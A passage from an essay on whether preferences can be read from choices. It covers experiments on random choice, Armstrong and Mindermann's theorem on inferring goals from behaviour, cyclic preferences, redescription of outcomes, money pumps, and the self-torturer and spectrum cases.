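The mixture guarantees her 7, which is more than either option alone or any other mix of the two would guarantee. This simplifies a model that Agranov and Ortoleva use, in which people mix options to hedge.

All three models fit a total of 70 equally well, but the order of the choices might help tell them apart. If her 30 Bs fell at random, she would pick B twice in a row about nine times. Someone who picked B to avoid boredom might never pick it twice in a row, and someone whose moods lasted for days would do so more than nine times. But mistakes can also come in runs, for example when she is tired.

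Adding a third option helps more. Suppose she also picks B over C 70 per cent of the time. The formula for errors then implies that she picks A over C about 84 per cent of the time, while a person whose ranking changes could do so anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of the time. If she picked A over C 50 per cent of the time, we could reject the formula but not the idea that she errs, because A and C might be unusually hard to compare.

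Models of deliberate randomisation differ from the other two in what can happen when an option is added to the menu. If someone always picks what is best at the time, adding an option can't make her choose any existing option more often, because an existing option that is best on the larger menu was already best on the smaller one. Economists call this condition Regularity. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, prove that their model of deliberate randomisation must violate it. Suppose a person has two valuations and chooses the mix of options with the highest guaranteed average value across them. A is worth 6 on both valuations, B is worth 0 on the first and 14 on the second, and C is worth 14 on the first and 0 on the second. With only A and B available, she always picks A, because any share of B lowers the guaranteed value. When C is added,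 an equal mix of B and C guarantees 7, so she now picks B half the time.

### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva tried to separate the explanations by removing the time between choices. Their 80 participants chose between pairs of lotteries, knowing that only one randomly selected decision would count for payment. In one part of the experiment, the researchers asked each question three times, mixed in with other questions and without warning. In a later part, they asked each question three times in a row and told participants to expect this.

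One experiment tested whether people's choices vary because their tastes change or because their thinking is limited. It asked participants the same questions repeatedly, sometimes consecutively and sometimes far apart. If either explanation were right, answers should stop varying when the repetitions were consecutive, because moods shouldn't change within seconds and someone who has just worked out an answer shouldn't need to work it out again. But 71 per cent of participants still gave different answers to the same question at least once, compared with 90 per cent when the repetitions were far apart. Most of those who varied their consecutive answers said afterwards that they had done so on purpose, often to hedge. And 29 per cent paid a small fee at least once to have a simulated coin decide for them.

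Standard theory doesn't explain why anyone would pay for this. The expected utility of a mixture lies between those of the two lotteries, so a person who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to mix. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a survey of later experiments, offers two explanations. People may have complete rankings that don't follow expected utility, or they may mix because they can't compare the lotteries.

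Their survey also includes choices that mattered a good deal to the people making them. Applicants to German universities had to submit several rankings of the universities at the same time, and the admissions system selected one at random to use. About 14 per cent submitted rankings that conflicted, although this gave them no strategic advantage. It is hard to attribute these conflicts to tastes changing over months.

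The experiment is less decisive about whims. Whims can come and go within seconds, but Agranov and Ortoleva's argument depends on tastes staying fixed from one question to the next. They acknowledge that their data don't rule out tastes that change that quickly. Participants' explanations make it less likely that changing tastes account for all the variation, but someone who acted on an impulse may afterwards describe it as a strategy. Participants who are told that they will get the same question three times may also infer that the experimenters expect different answers.

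### Close calls

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) accept that people sometimes want to choose at random when given a way to do it. But they argue that most variation in choices comes from ordinary errors in choosing between options of similar value.

Agranov and Ortoleva found that people varied their answers almost exclusively on "hard" questions, in which neither lottery was clearly better. They thought that differences in utility could not explain this. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that the average payoffs of the two lotteries differed by at most $7.25 in the hard questions and by at least $15 in the easy ones. No questions fell in between, so hard questions were almost indistinguishable from questions with close payoffs, for which the formula for errors predicts the most variation.

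In one experiment, 103 students in Zurich chose between 37 pairs of lotteries, four times each, with the repetitions far apart. For each pair, the students then chose an urn of four balls, and a ball drawn from it decided which lottery they got. A student who wanted a three in four chance of lottery A could choose an urn with three A balls. If she had been trying to get the same mixture through her repeated choices, she should have picked A in about three of the four earlier choices.

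The students chose a mixed urn 945 times, but the proportions matched their earlier choices in only 15 per cent of these cases. An exact match is a demanding test, because even a student who tossed a mental coin each time would pick each lottery exactly twice only 37.5 per cent of the time. But if the students had randomised their four choices in the same proportions as their urns, about 40 per cent of cases would still have matched. In 61 per cent of cases, the student had earlier picked the same lottery all four times, which randomising would have produced only about 25 per cent of the time. Most of the demand for mixtures therefore seems to have appeared only when someone offered them.

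In another of their experiments, 221 people chose to toss a coin 12 per cent of the time when tossing was free and 4.5 per cent when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. Nearly all noticed that questions were repeated, and most of those who noticed said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who said they hadn't, 12 described a change of heart and 10 described hedging, explanations that fit different models.

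The simple formula for errors predicts too many mistakes when one lottery gives at least as good a chance as the other of winning any given amount or more. If the utilities of two such lotteries are close, the formula predicts frequent mistakes, but only 4 of the 103 students ever varied their answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that models in which a person's attitude to risk varies can avoid this problem, because someone who prefers more money to less would never prefer the worse lottery, whatever her attitude to risk. But a varying attitude to risk sounds more like a changing taste than a mistake, so agreeing on the formula wouldn't settle whether varied answers are mistakes or changes in taste.

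The dispute is still open. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) used a design based on Agranov and Ortoleva's and again found persistent variation. They report that neither task difficulty nor mental load explained it. People varied their answers more when conspicuous features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, conflicted.

An economist's assumptions about noise also affect which preferences she attributes to people. Suppose the woman chooses between a sure sum and a larger but riskier prize, and picks the sure sum 70 per cent of the time. Then all the chances of winning are cut to a quarter. If she maximises expected utility but sometimes errs, the gap in expected utility between the options also shrinks to a quarter, and the formula for errors implies that she now picks the safer option only 55 per cent of the time. If her tastes change but she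 always maximises expected utility, the figure stays at 70, because each of her utility functions ranks the two pairs in the same way. An economist who assumes changing tastes would therefore count a fall from 70 to 55 as evidence against expected utility, while one who assumes errors would expect that fall from someone who maximises it.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend testing whether the majority choice changes between the pairs, because this test works under both models. An earlier survey classed 78 per cent of 143 experiments as consistent with the best-known violation of this kind. On the stricter test, 41 per cent show that violation and 7 per cent show the reverse.

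### Letting people correct themselves

Economists can also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which of several rules of rational choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule she had endorsed, she could revise the choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict in place. Many participants wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit them.

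This improves on the example of Savage, who revised his choices only after thinking of a new way to present them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed the rules before making the choices that broke them, so they weren't simply inventing a principle to justify a decision. Their revisions are good evidence that they regarded the original choices as mistakes, although people may feel some pressure to resolve a contradiction that an experimenter has just pointed out. The method is less useful for whims. The woman who picked B 30 times made 30 mistakes only if she thinks identical questions should get identical answers, and someone who enjoys variety can reasonably disagree.

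### Goals and errors

These experiments all rely on assumptions about how people err, how quickly their tastes change, or whether they report those tastes accurately. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies to any observer.

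Suppose an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't teach him anything. He wants to explain her behaviour as the combination of a goal and a planner. The planner is whatever leads from her goal to her actions, including her biases and errors. An explanation fits if the planner, applied to the goal, produces exactly what she does.

The proof takes one step. Choose any goal, and combine it with a planner that ignores goals and simply reproduces her behaviour. This combination fits, so her behaviour can't rule out any goal whatsoever. Armstrong and Mindermann then describe three extreme explanations that fit any person:

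| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Score 1 for doing what she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the highest score |
| Score −1 for doing what she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the lowest score |
| No goal | Reproduces her behaviour |

Suppose the café customer would order coffee on cold days and juice on hot ones. A perfect maximiser would order this way because it wants to. A perfect minimiser has the opposite goal and fails as badly as possible, so it would order the same drinks. The maximiser's explanation treats every whim as a preference, while the explanation without a goal treats every choice as a whim with no preference behind it. Nothing the customer could do would favour one of these two explanations over the other.

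Looking for the simplest explanation does not let the observer choose among the three in the table, because all three are among the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and a planner. Applying the planner to the goal gives the person's behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each explanation in the table adds only a few lines of code to a description of her behaviour.

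We can't even tell a realistic explanation of someone's behaviour from its opposite by choosing the simpler one. Suppose a woman wants to be healthy and usually acts sensibly. If we reverse both her goal and her planner, the process that turns goals into actions, we get someone who wants to be ill and usually defeats her own purpose, with exactly the same behaviour. Written as a program, the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original because it needs little more than two extra minus signs.

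Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming to prove it, that realistic explanations are more complicated than the extreme ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include details like these for every bias a person has.

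The argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, meaning one that can briefly express simple operations such as reversing a goal. They also consider measures that count a program's running time, and find that these don't solve the problem either.

Nobody seriously believes that the customer is a perfect minimiser. The theorem is useful because it shows that we can't reject the idea on the grounds that it conflicts with her behaviour or is too complicated. Since people often agree about what others want and when those others are being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions.

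This partly answers the sceptic's 2009 question about how to tell signal from noise in people's choices. An observer can't do it from behaviour alone, even in principle. The opponent replied that people recognise their own errors. But saying "I meant tea" is also behaviour, and the observer's complete record already includes it. It is evidence of an error only if the observer assumes that the speaker usually reports her wishes sincerely and accurately. Most people would accept that assumption, and the opponent's argument needs no stronger one.

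### Assumptions that help

The most common assumption is that people pursue their goals but make random errors, as in the formula for errors. This works badly when the errors are systematic. Suppose a man means to go to bed early but stays up on 95 nights out of 100. Under the formula, this counts as a strong preference for staying up, and observing more nights only makes that estimate more certain. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that instead assumes a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future, and estimates its strength together with the person's preferences. This is an improvement if the man has that particular bias.

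A more promising approach is to measure errors on tasks where the goal is known. Si describes an experiment in which people had to say which of two lotteries had the higher average payoff, instead of which they would choose. This question has a correct answer, so the error rate measures how hard people find the comparison, regardless of their tastes. If people got it wrong 30 per cent of the time, we would have some reason to attribute a 70–30 split in their choices between the same lotteries to error. But we would still have to assume that they make similar errors when choosing for themselves, and there is no comparable test for choices between coffee and tea.

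Observers can also look for evidence of how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob's confidence suggests that his is even stronger. She calls, meaning she stays in and they compare hands. Her call fits two opposite goals. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. If we could see that she had calculated the odds and ignored Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which process in her brain was the calculation and which was about Bob, and identifying them also requires interpretation.

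Adamo and Coricelli collected cruder evidence of this kind by tracking people's mouse movements as they chose between lotteries. They found that a measure of the cursor's path predicted varying choices better than response times did. A wandering cursor might suggest that someone felt drawn to both options, but she could feel that way whether she was about to make a mistake, follow a whim or hedge.

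### Picking, endorsing and following a whim

A whim could also be an arbitrary pick, rather than a mistake or a passing preference. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing an option for a reason from picking one when there is no reason to favour it over the others. A shopper facing a shelf of identical tins of soup wants one but doesn't care which, so she picks one. She is not irrational, and her pick is not evidence of how she ranks the tins.

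Someone who picks without a preference needn't pick each option equally often. The woman who took A 70 times and B 30 times may be indifferent and usually reach for whatever is on her right. Adding a small bonus to B would test this, as with the lotteries that each beat the next. If she is indifferent, she should take B every time once it is slightly better.

Many people who vary their choices would probably fail this test. In another experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, people could mix a sure sum with an even chance of $20 or nothing. On average, they wanted to mix for every sum between $5.30 and $12. Anyone who prefers more money to less can be indifferent between the gamble and only one sure sum, so indifference alone can't explain mixing over such a wide range. These people may be hedging, or they may find the sure sum and the gamble hard to compare.

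In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt sorted impulses by people's desires about their own desires, which are close to meta-preferences. One of his examples is a drug addict who, like Harsanyi's, wants to resist the drug. When he takes it, he acts on one of his desires, but against the one he identifies with. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

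Like meta-preferences, this gives a clear answer about Wednesday's juice if the customer has a view about her impulses, but few people have a view about every drink they order. She may be a wanton about juice, in which case there is no answer to whether the impulse was really hers. In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson objected more generally that a desire about a desire is still a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the one it is about.

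Some people want to be free to follow their whims. The forum essay *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* discusses people whose tastes depend on what they have had recently, such as someone who wants oranges after eating apples all week. She may wrongly predict that she will want apples again tomorrow, and the essay concludes that it is better to assess such preferences over time than to ask about them at a single moment. A commenter adds that the wish "to be able to follow my illegible whims" seems very common and strong, and that discussions of preference haven't modelled it well.

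A person who wants to follow her whims has a stable preference that her choices of drink don't directly reveal. Suppose she picks A on 70 mornings out of 100 and B on the other 30. An observer who concluded that she prefers A and always gave it to her would frustrate her wish to decide on the day, and so would one who copied her proportions. Now suppose she can sign up for A every morning, for a machine that serves A at random 70 per cent of the time, or for a free choice each morning. If her Bs were mistakes, she does best with A every morning. If she only wanted a 70–30 mixture, the machine is as good as choosing for herself. If her taste changes, or she wants to follow her whims, she needs the free choice, because the machine would sometimes serve B when she felt like A. The plan she signs up for is better evidence of her preference than her 100 choices, provided that she understands why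 she made those choices and doesn't pick the flexible plan merely because she dislikes commitments.

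## Whether preferences over whole world histories can be cyclic

The woman who signs up for a free choice of drink each morning is choosing a plan for a hundred mornings. That plan is consistent even if her daily choices seem inconsistent. In the 2009 exchange, the sceptic's opponent made a similar point about whole histories of the world. On that view, a person's real preferences are between such histories, and a cycle among drinks is no reason to expect a cycle among histories.

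### Describing the options more finely

A dinner guest leaves the last apple in the fruit basket out of politeness, but she would have taken one if there had been two. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote this example from Amartya Sen and note that her two choices break most of the standard conditions of consistency. With two apples in the basket, she could still have taken none, which is what she chose when there was only one.

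The contradiction disappears if we describe her options as she sees them. She ranks taking an apple and leaving another first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that an observer can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

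Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and list separately what politeness forbids on each menu. The guest then ranks an apple above nothing, and her ranking applies only to what she may politely take. This method needs some limit on what counts as a norm, because a norm that forbade everything except what a person actually takes would make any choices consistent.

The British philosopher John Broome gives an example of preferences that form a loop, unlike the guest's choices, which only conflict between two menus. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes the example. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him and choosing Rome instead would be cultured rather than cowardly. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because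 it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains.

Maurice's reasons make sense, and describing his options in more detail removes the cycle. He prefers staying at home without being a coward to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home as a coward.

But this works for any loop, so if any difference between options may count, transitivity rules out no preferences. We can split the café customer's coffee into "coffee when the alternative is tea" and "coffee when the alternative is juice". She then ranks the first of these above tea, tea above juice, and juice above the second. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return but likes Fiat shares when the alternative is Renault and hates them when it is Volkswagen. His preferences look silly, but the same method makes them transitive.

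Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, make a similar complaint about Sen's examples. If we include the rest of the menu in each option's description, different menus no longer have any options in common. A condition on choices from overlapping menus then holds trivially, because no two menus overlap.

### From drinks to histories

Hausman thinks the usual axioms require very comprehensive options. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much he has eaten, whether he is on a diet, and whether the ice cream might drip on his suit. For his preference to be the same in every context, he would have to compare complete states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops. Hausman regards this as an idealisation. Since Jack may also care about what happens before and after, the options would have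 to be complete world histories.

A utility function over histories can reproduce any behaviour. For the café customer, we can assign 1 to every history in which she always acts as she really would, and 0 to every other history. This turns the goal of the perfect maximiser in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof into a utility function over histories.

This is consistent with the proof that no assignment of numbers to three drinks can fit the customer's loop. Numbers assigned to whole histories can fit her choices, because two histories in which she drinks coffee can have different numbers.

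Nobody's choices between complete histories can form a loop, because a complete history includes what was on offer. If the customer takes coffee when she could have had tea, she brings about a history in which she turned down tea. To choose in a loop among three histories, she would have to be offered each of them twice, with a different alternative each time, but a history that contains one of those choices can't also be an option in the other. Her choices would therefore fit a ranking whatever she preferred, so they are no evidence that her preferences over histories form one.

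If a person's preferences are only their choices, actual or hypothetical, then their preferences over complete histories can't be cyclic, and most pairs of histories are left unranked. The opponent in 2009 thought that the sceptic believed in such cycles only because of equating preference with choice. This seems to be the wrong way round, since the belief requires preferences to be more than choices.

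### Which differences may count

Philosophers who want transitivity to rule out some preferences have tried to limit how options can be redescribed. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) addresses followers of David Hume, who believe that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including loops. If anyone can remove a loop by redescribing the options, this added claim rules nothing out.

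In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Maurice may distinguish two ways of staying at home if one of them really is cowardly. The café customer may not count her coffee as two different outcomes depending on which drink she turned down, because that presumably gives her no good reason to value the coffee differently, so her preferences remain cyclic.

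Accepting this limit means giving up the Humean view, because the limit implies that a preference between the two coffees would be irrational by itself. Filipović also finds the limit hard to apply. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but would spend his week at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so if he had just refused to go to the mountains. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish the outcomes, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of certain comparisons isn't. If it isn't, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that matters to him.

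The American philosopher James Dreier wanted to keep the Humean view. His *Rational preference* (1996) asks whether decision theory can account for practical rationality, and he proposes to test redescriptions against preferences that a person could never act on. Maurice ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering. If his preferences are transitive, he must also rank staying at home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can never make that choice, because turning down mountaineering makes staying at home cowardly, but he can imagine it. The finer description eliminates the cycle in his preferences if he would stay at home once the cowardice was removed, but not if he would still go mountaineering.

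As Filipović points out, Herb could pass this test. He might sincerely prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen. Dreier's rule would then count his preferences as transitive without explaining why they are rational. This is a serious problem for a theory of rationality, but less so if we only want to know what Herb prefers. If he does care which shares he turned down, his ranking is odd but not cyclic. The café customer would probably fail the test, because she would say that a coffee is the same whatever the alternative was. In both cases the evidence is what the person says about an imaginary comparison, and choice data can't replace it.

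Another approach is to allow any description but restrict the utility function. The philosopher Schwarz, writing about similar problems with attitudes to risk, says he would try to keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function instead. For the customer, we might require that a history's utility depend only on what she drinks and how much money she has. Some behaviour would then fit no permitted utility function. But the restriction is an assumption about what she cares about, so an observer needs evidence for it beyond the choices it is meant to explain.

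### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that they can cost a person money. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes proposed it in 1955, and philosophers call it the money pump. Suppose the café customer has $10 and a voucher for a coffee at noon tomorrow. She prefers juice to coffee, tea to juice, and coffee to tea. A dealer offers, for $1, to replace her voucher with one for a drink she prefers, and each preference is strong enough for her to pay the $1.

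| | Voucher | Money |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Coffee | $10 |
| After the first swap | Juice | $9 |
| After the second swap | Tea | $8 |
| After the third swap | Coffee | $7 |

She has the same voucher as before and $3 less, and the dealer can start again. He needs no information that she lacks.

The money-pump argument assumes that a person with cyclic preferences will follow every arrow in her preference graph. The online essay that distinguished two meanings of such an arrow objects that this would be stupid, because anyone who can plan will see that coffee and $7 is worse than coffee and $10. The essay admits that it is unclear where a planner with these preferences should stop.

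Whether planning helps depends on the dealer. Suppose she knows that he will make at most three offers and will leave for good if she refuses one. If she has a tea voucher at the third offer, she will trade it for coffee. So if she trades juice for tea at the second offer, she will end up with coffee. She prefers juice to coffee, so she refuses the second offer. She therefore accepts only the first offer and ends up with juice and $9, which she prefers to coffee and $10.

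Suppose that he will come back three times whatever she does, and always offer the drink she prefers to the one she has. On his last visit she will accept. On his second visit, she knows that accepting both remaining offers will move her two steps round the loop, while refusing now will move her only one. She prefers the drink two steps away to the one that is one step away, so she accepts. On his first visit, accepting leads to coffee and $7, and refusing leads to tea and $8. She prefers coffee to tea by more than $1, so she accepts. She loses $3 even though she foresaw every offer and how she would respond. The Swedish philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a money pump of this kind in 2000. She could keep her money by deciding at the start to refuse every offer, but only if she would stick to that decision when the dealer came.

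A reader of the essay replied that its options were too small, and that preferences should rank whole histories. A customer who enjoys swapping vouchers may prefer a history with three swaps and $7 to one with no swaps and $10. She pays for something she likes, and her preferences are not cyclic. The essay's author objected that money pumps would then make no sense, because they involve people who trade one option for another and then for a third, and nobody owns a complete history to trade for the next. Outside science fiction, nobody chooses between two complete histories either. The author also thought that a theory of such preferences would have very little content, because it would permit almost any pattern of behaviour.

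The reader answered that a person who trades a shirt also helps determine which history comes about. Someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays might sensibly pay $1 to change every Saturday and every Monday. But suppose that, for next Monday, he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. If he has a ticket for a red shirt, a dealer can swap it for yellow, then green, then red again, charging him $1 for the last swap. If he cares only about which shirt he wears on which day and how much money he has, he ends up in a history he ranks below the one in which he never traded.

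This reply seems correct, but only with the condition about what he cares about. If he cares only about the shirts, his loop of shirts is also a loop of histories, since three histories that differ only in Monday's shirt would form a loop. The pump then works on him. If he also cares about the trades themselves, his preferences over histories may not form a loop. An observer who sees him hand over the dollar can't tell which is true.

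Filipović shows that someone with transitive preferences can lose money in the same way. Maurice starts with a mountaineering trip, pays $1 to swap it for a trip to Rome, and pays another $1 to stay at home instead. The dealer then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Refusing it would now be cowardly, so he pays a third dollar and ends up with the trip he started with. His preferences between finely described options are transitive throughout. Broome replies that the dealer has cheated by changing what staying at home involves, "as though you stole his shirt and then sold it back to him". Filipović thinks this reply fails because the dealer knows nothing that Maurice doesn't.

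Even if Broome is right about the cheating, the example shows that a pump works on things people can exchange, such as trips and vouchers. A pump is a poor test for loops among the finer options that Broome's defence of transitivity relies on. Filipović therefore recommends using coarse descriptions and accepting that transitivity is not a universal requirement of rationality. Anand (1993) also argues in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference* that rational people need not have transitive preferences. If Maurice accepts the first trip that is good enough, he can keep his loop and never pay anyone. Filipović also cites a review of more than a hundred studies that found no evidence of people losing money to a pump, although that may only mean that dealers who run pumps are rare.

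### Hypothetical choices and actual valuations

In *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism* (1997), Jordan Howard Sobel (not the Sobel who criticised full-information accounts) argues that pairwise preferences, which he treats as a kind of hypothetical choice, can be cyclic even in a rational person. But he argues that preferences in the full sense, which compare a person's actual valuations, can't be cyclic.

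Staying at home would be cowardly if Maurice's only alternative were going to the mountains, but not if it were going to Rome. His hypothetical choices form a loop because we have taken them from different situations that can't all be actual. If we instead ask how much he now values each possible history, each history gets one value, and a ranking by those values can't form a loop.

This is probably the best argument that preferences over histories can't be cyclic, but it assumes that people value histories one at a time. Someone who only compares them in pairs, as the traveller compared her hotels, has no separate value for each. Sobel's conclusion would be true of anyone who values histories separately, but we would still need to know whether people do.

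### Loops that survive reflection

The American philosopher Warren Quinn's 1990 example of the self-torturer is meant to show cyclic preferences that can't be explained by a whim or a slip. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down. He can try out the settings first, so he knows what they are like.

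At each setting, he would rather go up one and have another $10,000. But at setting 1,000 he is in agony, and he would gladly return his $10 million to be back at 0. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. This loop is much harder to dismiss than the one in the example of the thousand cups of coffee, because the money turns every tie between neighbouring settings into a strict preference. Each option also covers the rest of his life, at some setting and with some sum of money.

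One reply starts from the assumption that he would give up more than $10 million to escape the pain at the top. If he reached it in 1,000 steps, the average step must have added pain he would give up more than $10,000 to escape. At least one step therefore wasn't worth the money, even if he couldn't feel it. This is persuasive if each setting has its own value and we can add up the differences. But values can't form a loop, so a defender of the loop would reject that assumption.

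Quinn accepted that the man's preferences are intransitive and didn't think this made them irrational. He thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he would prefer to take one more step when he got there. This is sensible advice, but the man's preferences would still be cyclic if he followed it.

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin defend a similar loop without relying on differences too small to feel. A life with two years of terrible torture seems better than one with slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long. That second life seems better than a third, in which the pain is slightly milder again and lasts twice as long again. Repeating this step eventually leads to a very long life with a pain no worse than a mosquito bite. Most people think the torture is worse than that, however long the itching lasts. Rachels and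 Temkin were writing about which lives are better, but someone who accepts all these judgements, and prefers what she thinks better, will have cyclic preferences between whole lives. She could extend each life to a complete history by keeping everything else the same.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve and the economist Ken Binmore replied to both kinds of case in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006). They argue that the version in which no step does perceptible harm contradicts itself. If no step changed how the man felt, he would feel the same at 1,000 as at 0, but in the story he is in agony at 1,000. A defender could answer that two pains may differ even if no one can tell them apart. In that case, some steps do make his pain worse, and he is wrong to treat them as harmless.

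If people can feel the difference between neighbouring pains, Voorhoeve and Binmore think a rule of thumb produces the cycle. When two options are very similar in one respect, people ignore that respect and compare them by the other. So they compare neighbouring pains, which are similar in intensity, by duration, but they compare torture with a mosquito bite by intensity. Tversky designed his gambles around the same kind of rule. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that rational people will revise their preferences when they see that the rule leads to a cycle.

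This explains well why every step seems attractive. It is less clear whether people who saw the whole loop would revise their preferences, since Temkin and Rachels saw it and kept their judgements about the steps. They could still be wrong, but we can't call their loop an oversight. The explanation also doesn't show which step to give up.

Anyone who keeps the usual judgement about torture and wants a transitive ranking must give up one of the steps. They must then accept that somewhere in the series there is a pain so bad that no length of a barely milder one could outweigh it. Many people find this hard to believe, though perhaps no harder than cyclic preferences. Knutsson, who writes about the comparison of harms, has a term for a similar but stronger relation. He calls one bad thing strongly lexical to another if any amount of the first, however small, is worse than any amount of the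 second, however large. The usual judgement about torture is weaker, because it concerns two years of torture and not a single moment.

The last comparison may also be unreliable, because nobody knows what a life that long would be like. Suppose the series has 100 levels of pain and each of the 99 steps doubles the duration. Two years of torture then becomes more than 10³⁰ years of itching, whereas the universe is about 14 billion years old. A person who says the torture is worse may in effect be comparing it with a few decades of itching, because she can't imagine more.

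### Evidence about things too large to grasp

The same problem affects all our evidence about histories. A single day with 30 yes-or-no decisions can go more than a billion ways, and complete histories differ in far more than one person's decisions, so nobody can think about even a small fraction of them.

People are indifferent to most details of a world history. The café customer doesn't care where a particular grain of dust was five billion years ago, so we can treat histories that differ only in that way as one. If she takes coffee over tea in summer and winter, alone and in company, we have good evidence that she prefers histories with coffee to otherwise identical histories with tea, a preference that covers an unlimited number of pairs. Three such preferences that formed a loop would likewise be evidence of a loop among histories, provided she also told us that she didn't care what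 she had turned down.

This method works badly when how much she values one thing depends on another. How much she values a quiet year may depend on whether she has spent the previous ten years alone, and a list of separate preferences would leave that out. Her choices are not much help, because each leaves most of the future open. If she takes a job in another city, she may be choosing the life she expects it to lead to, and that expectation may be wrong.

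If we ask a person which history she prefers, our question can describe each one in only a few words. Someone who says that two years of torture is worse than 10³⁰ years of itching is comparing two short descriptions and filling in the rest herself. The 2009 argument about imprecise questions applies equally to answers that form a cycle and answers that don't, so it can't be a reason to discount the cycles in the spectrum cases while trusting the orderly answers people give elsewhere.

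The essay's author said they had no immediate preferences about complete lives and could only work them out from preferences about the events in them. This suggests that better evidence would come from studying how a person combines her preferences about events. If she gives each event a score and adds up the scores for each life, her preferences between lives can't form a loop. They can if she compares two lives one feature at a time and prefers the one that wins on most features, which is how the customer who judged drinks by taste, price and health came to choose them in a loop. We could use small examples, such as holidays or flats, to see whether she judges each option on its own or compares them side by side.

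We would still have to assume that she would use the same method for complete histories. She may never have used any method for them, because she has never needed to. In that case, there may be no answer to whether her preferences over histories are cyclic, just as a committee has no collective ranking of candidates until it has chosen a voting method.
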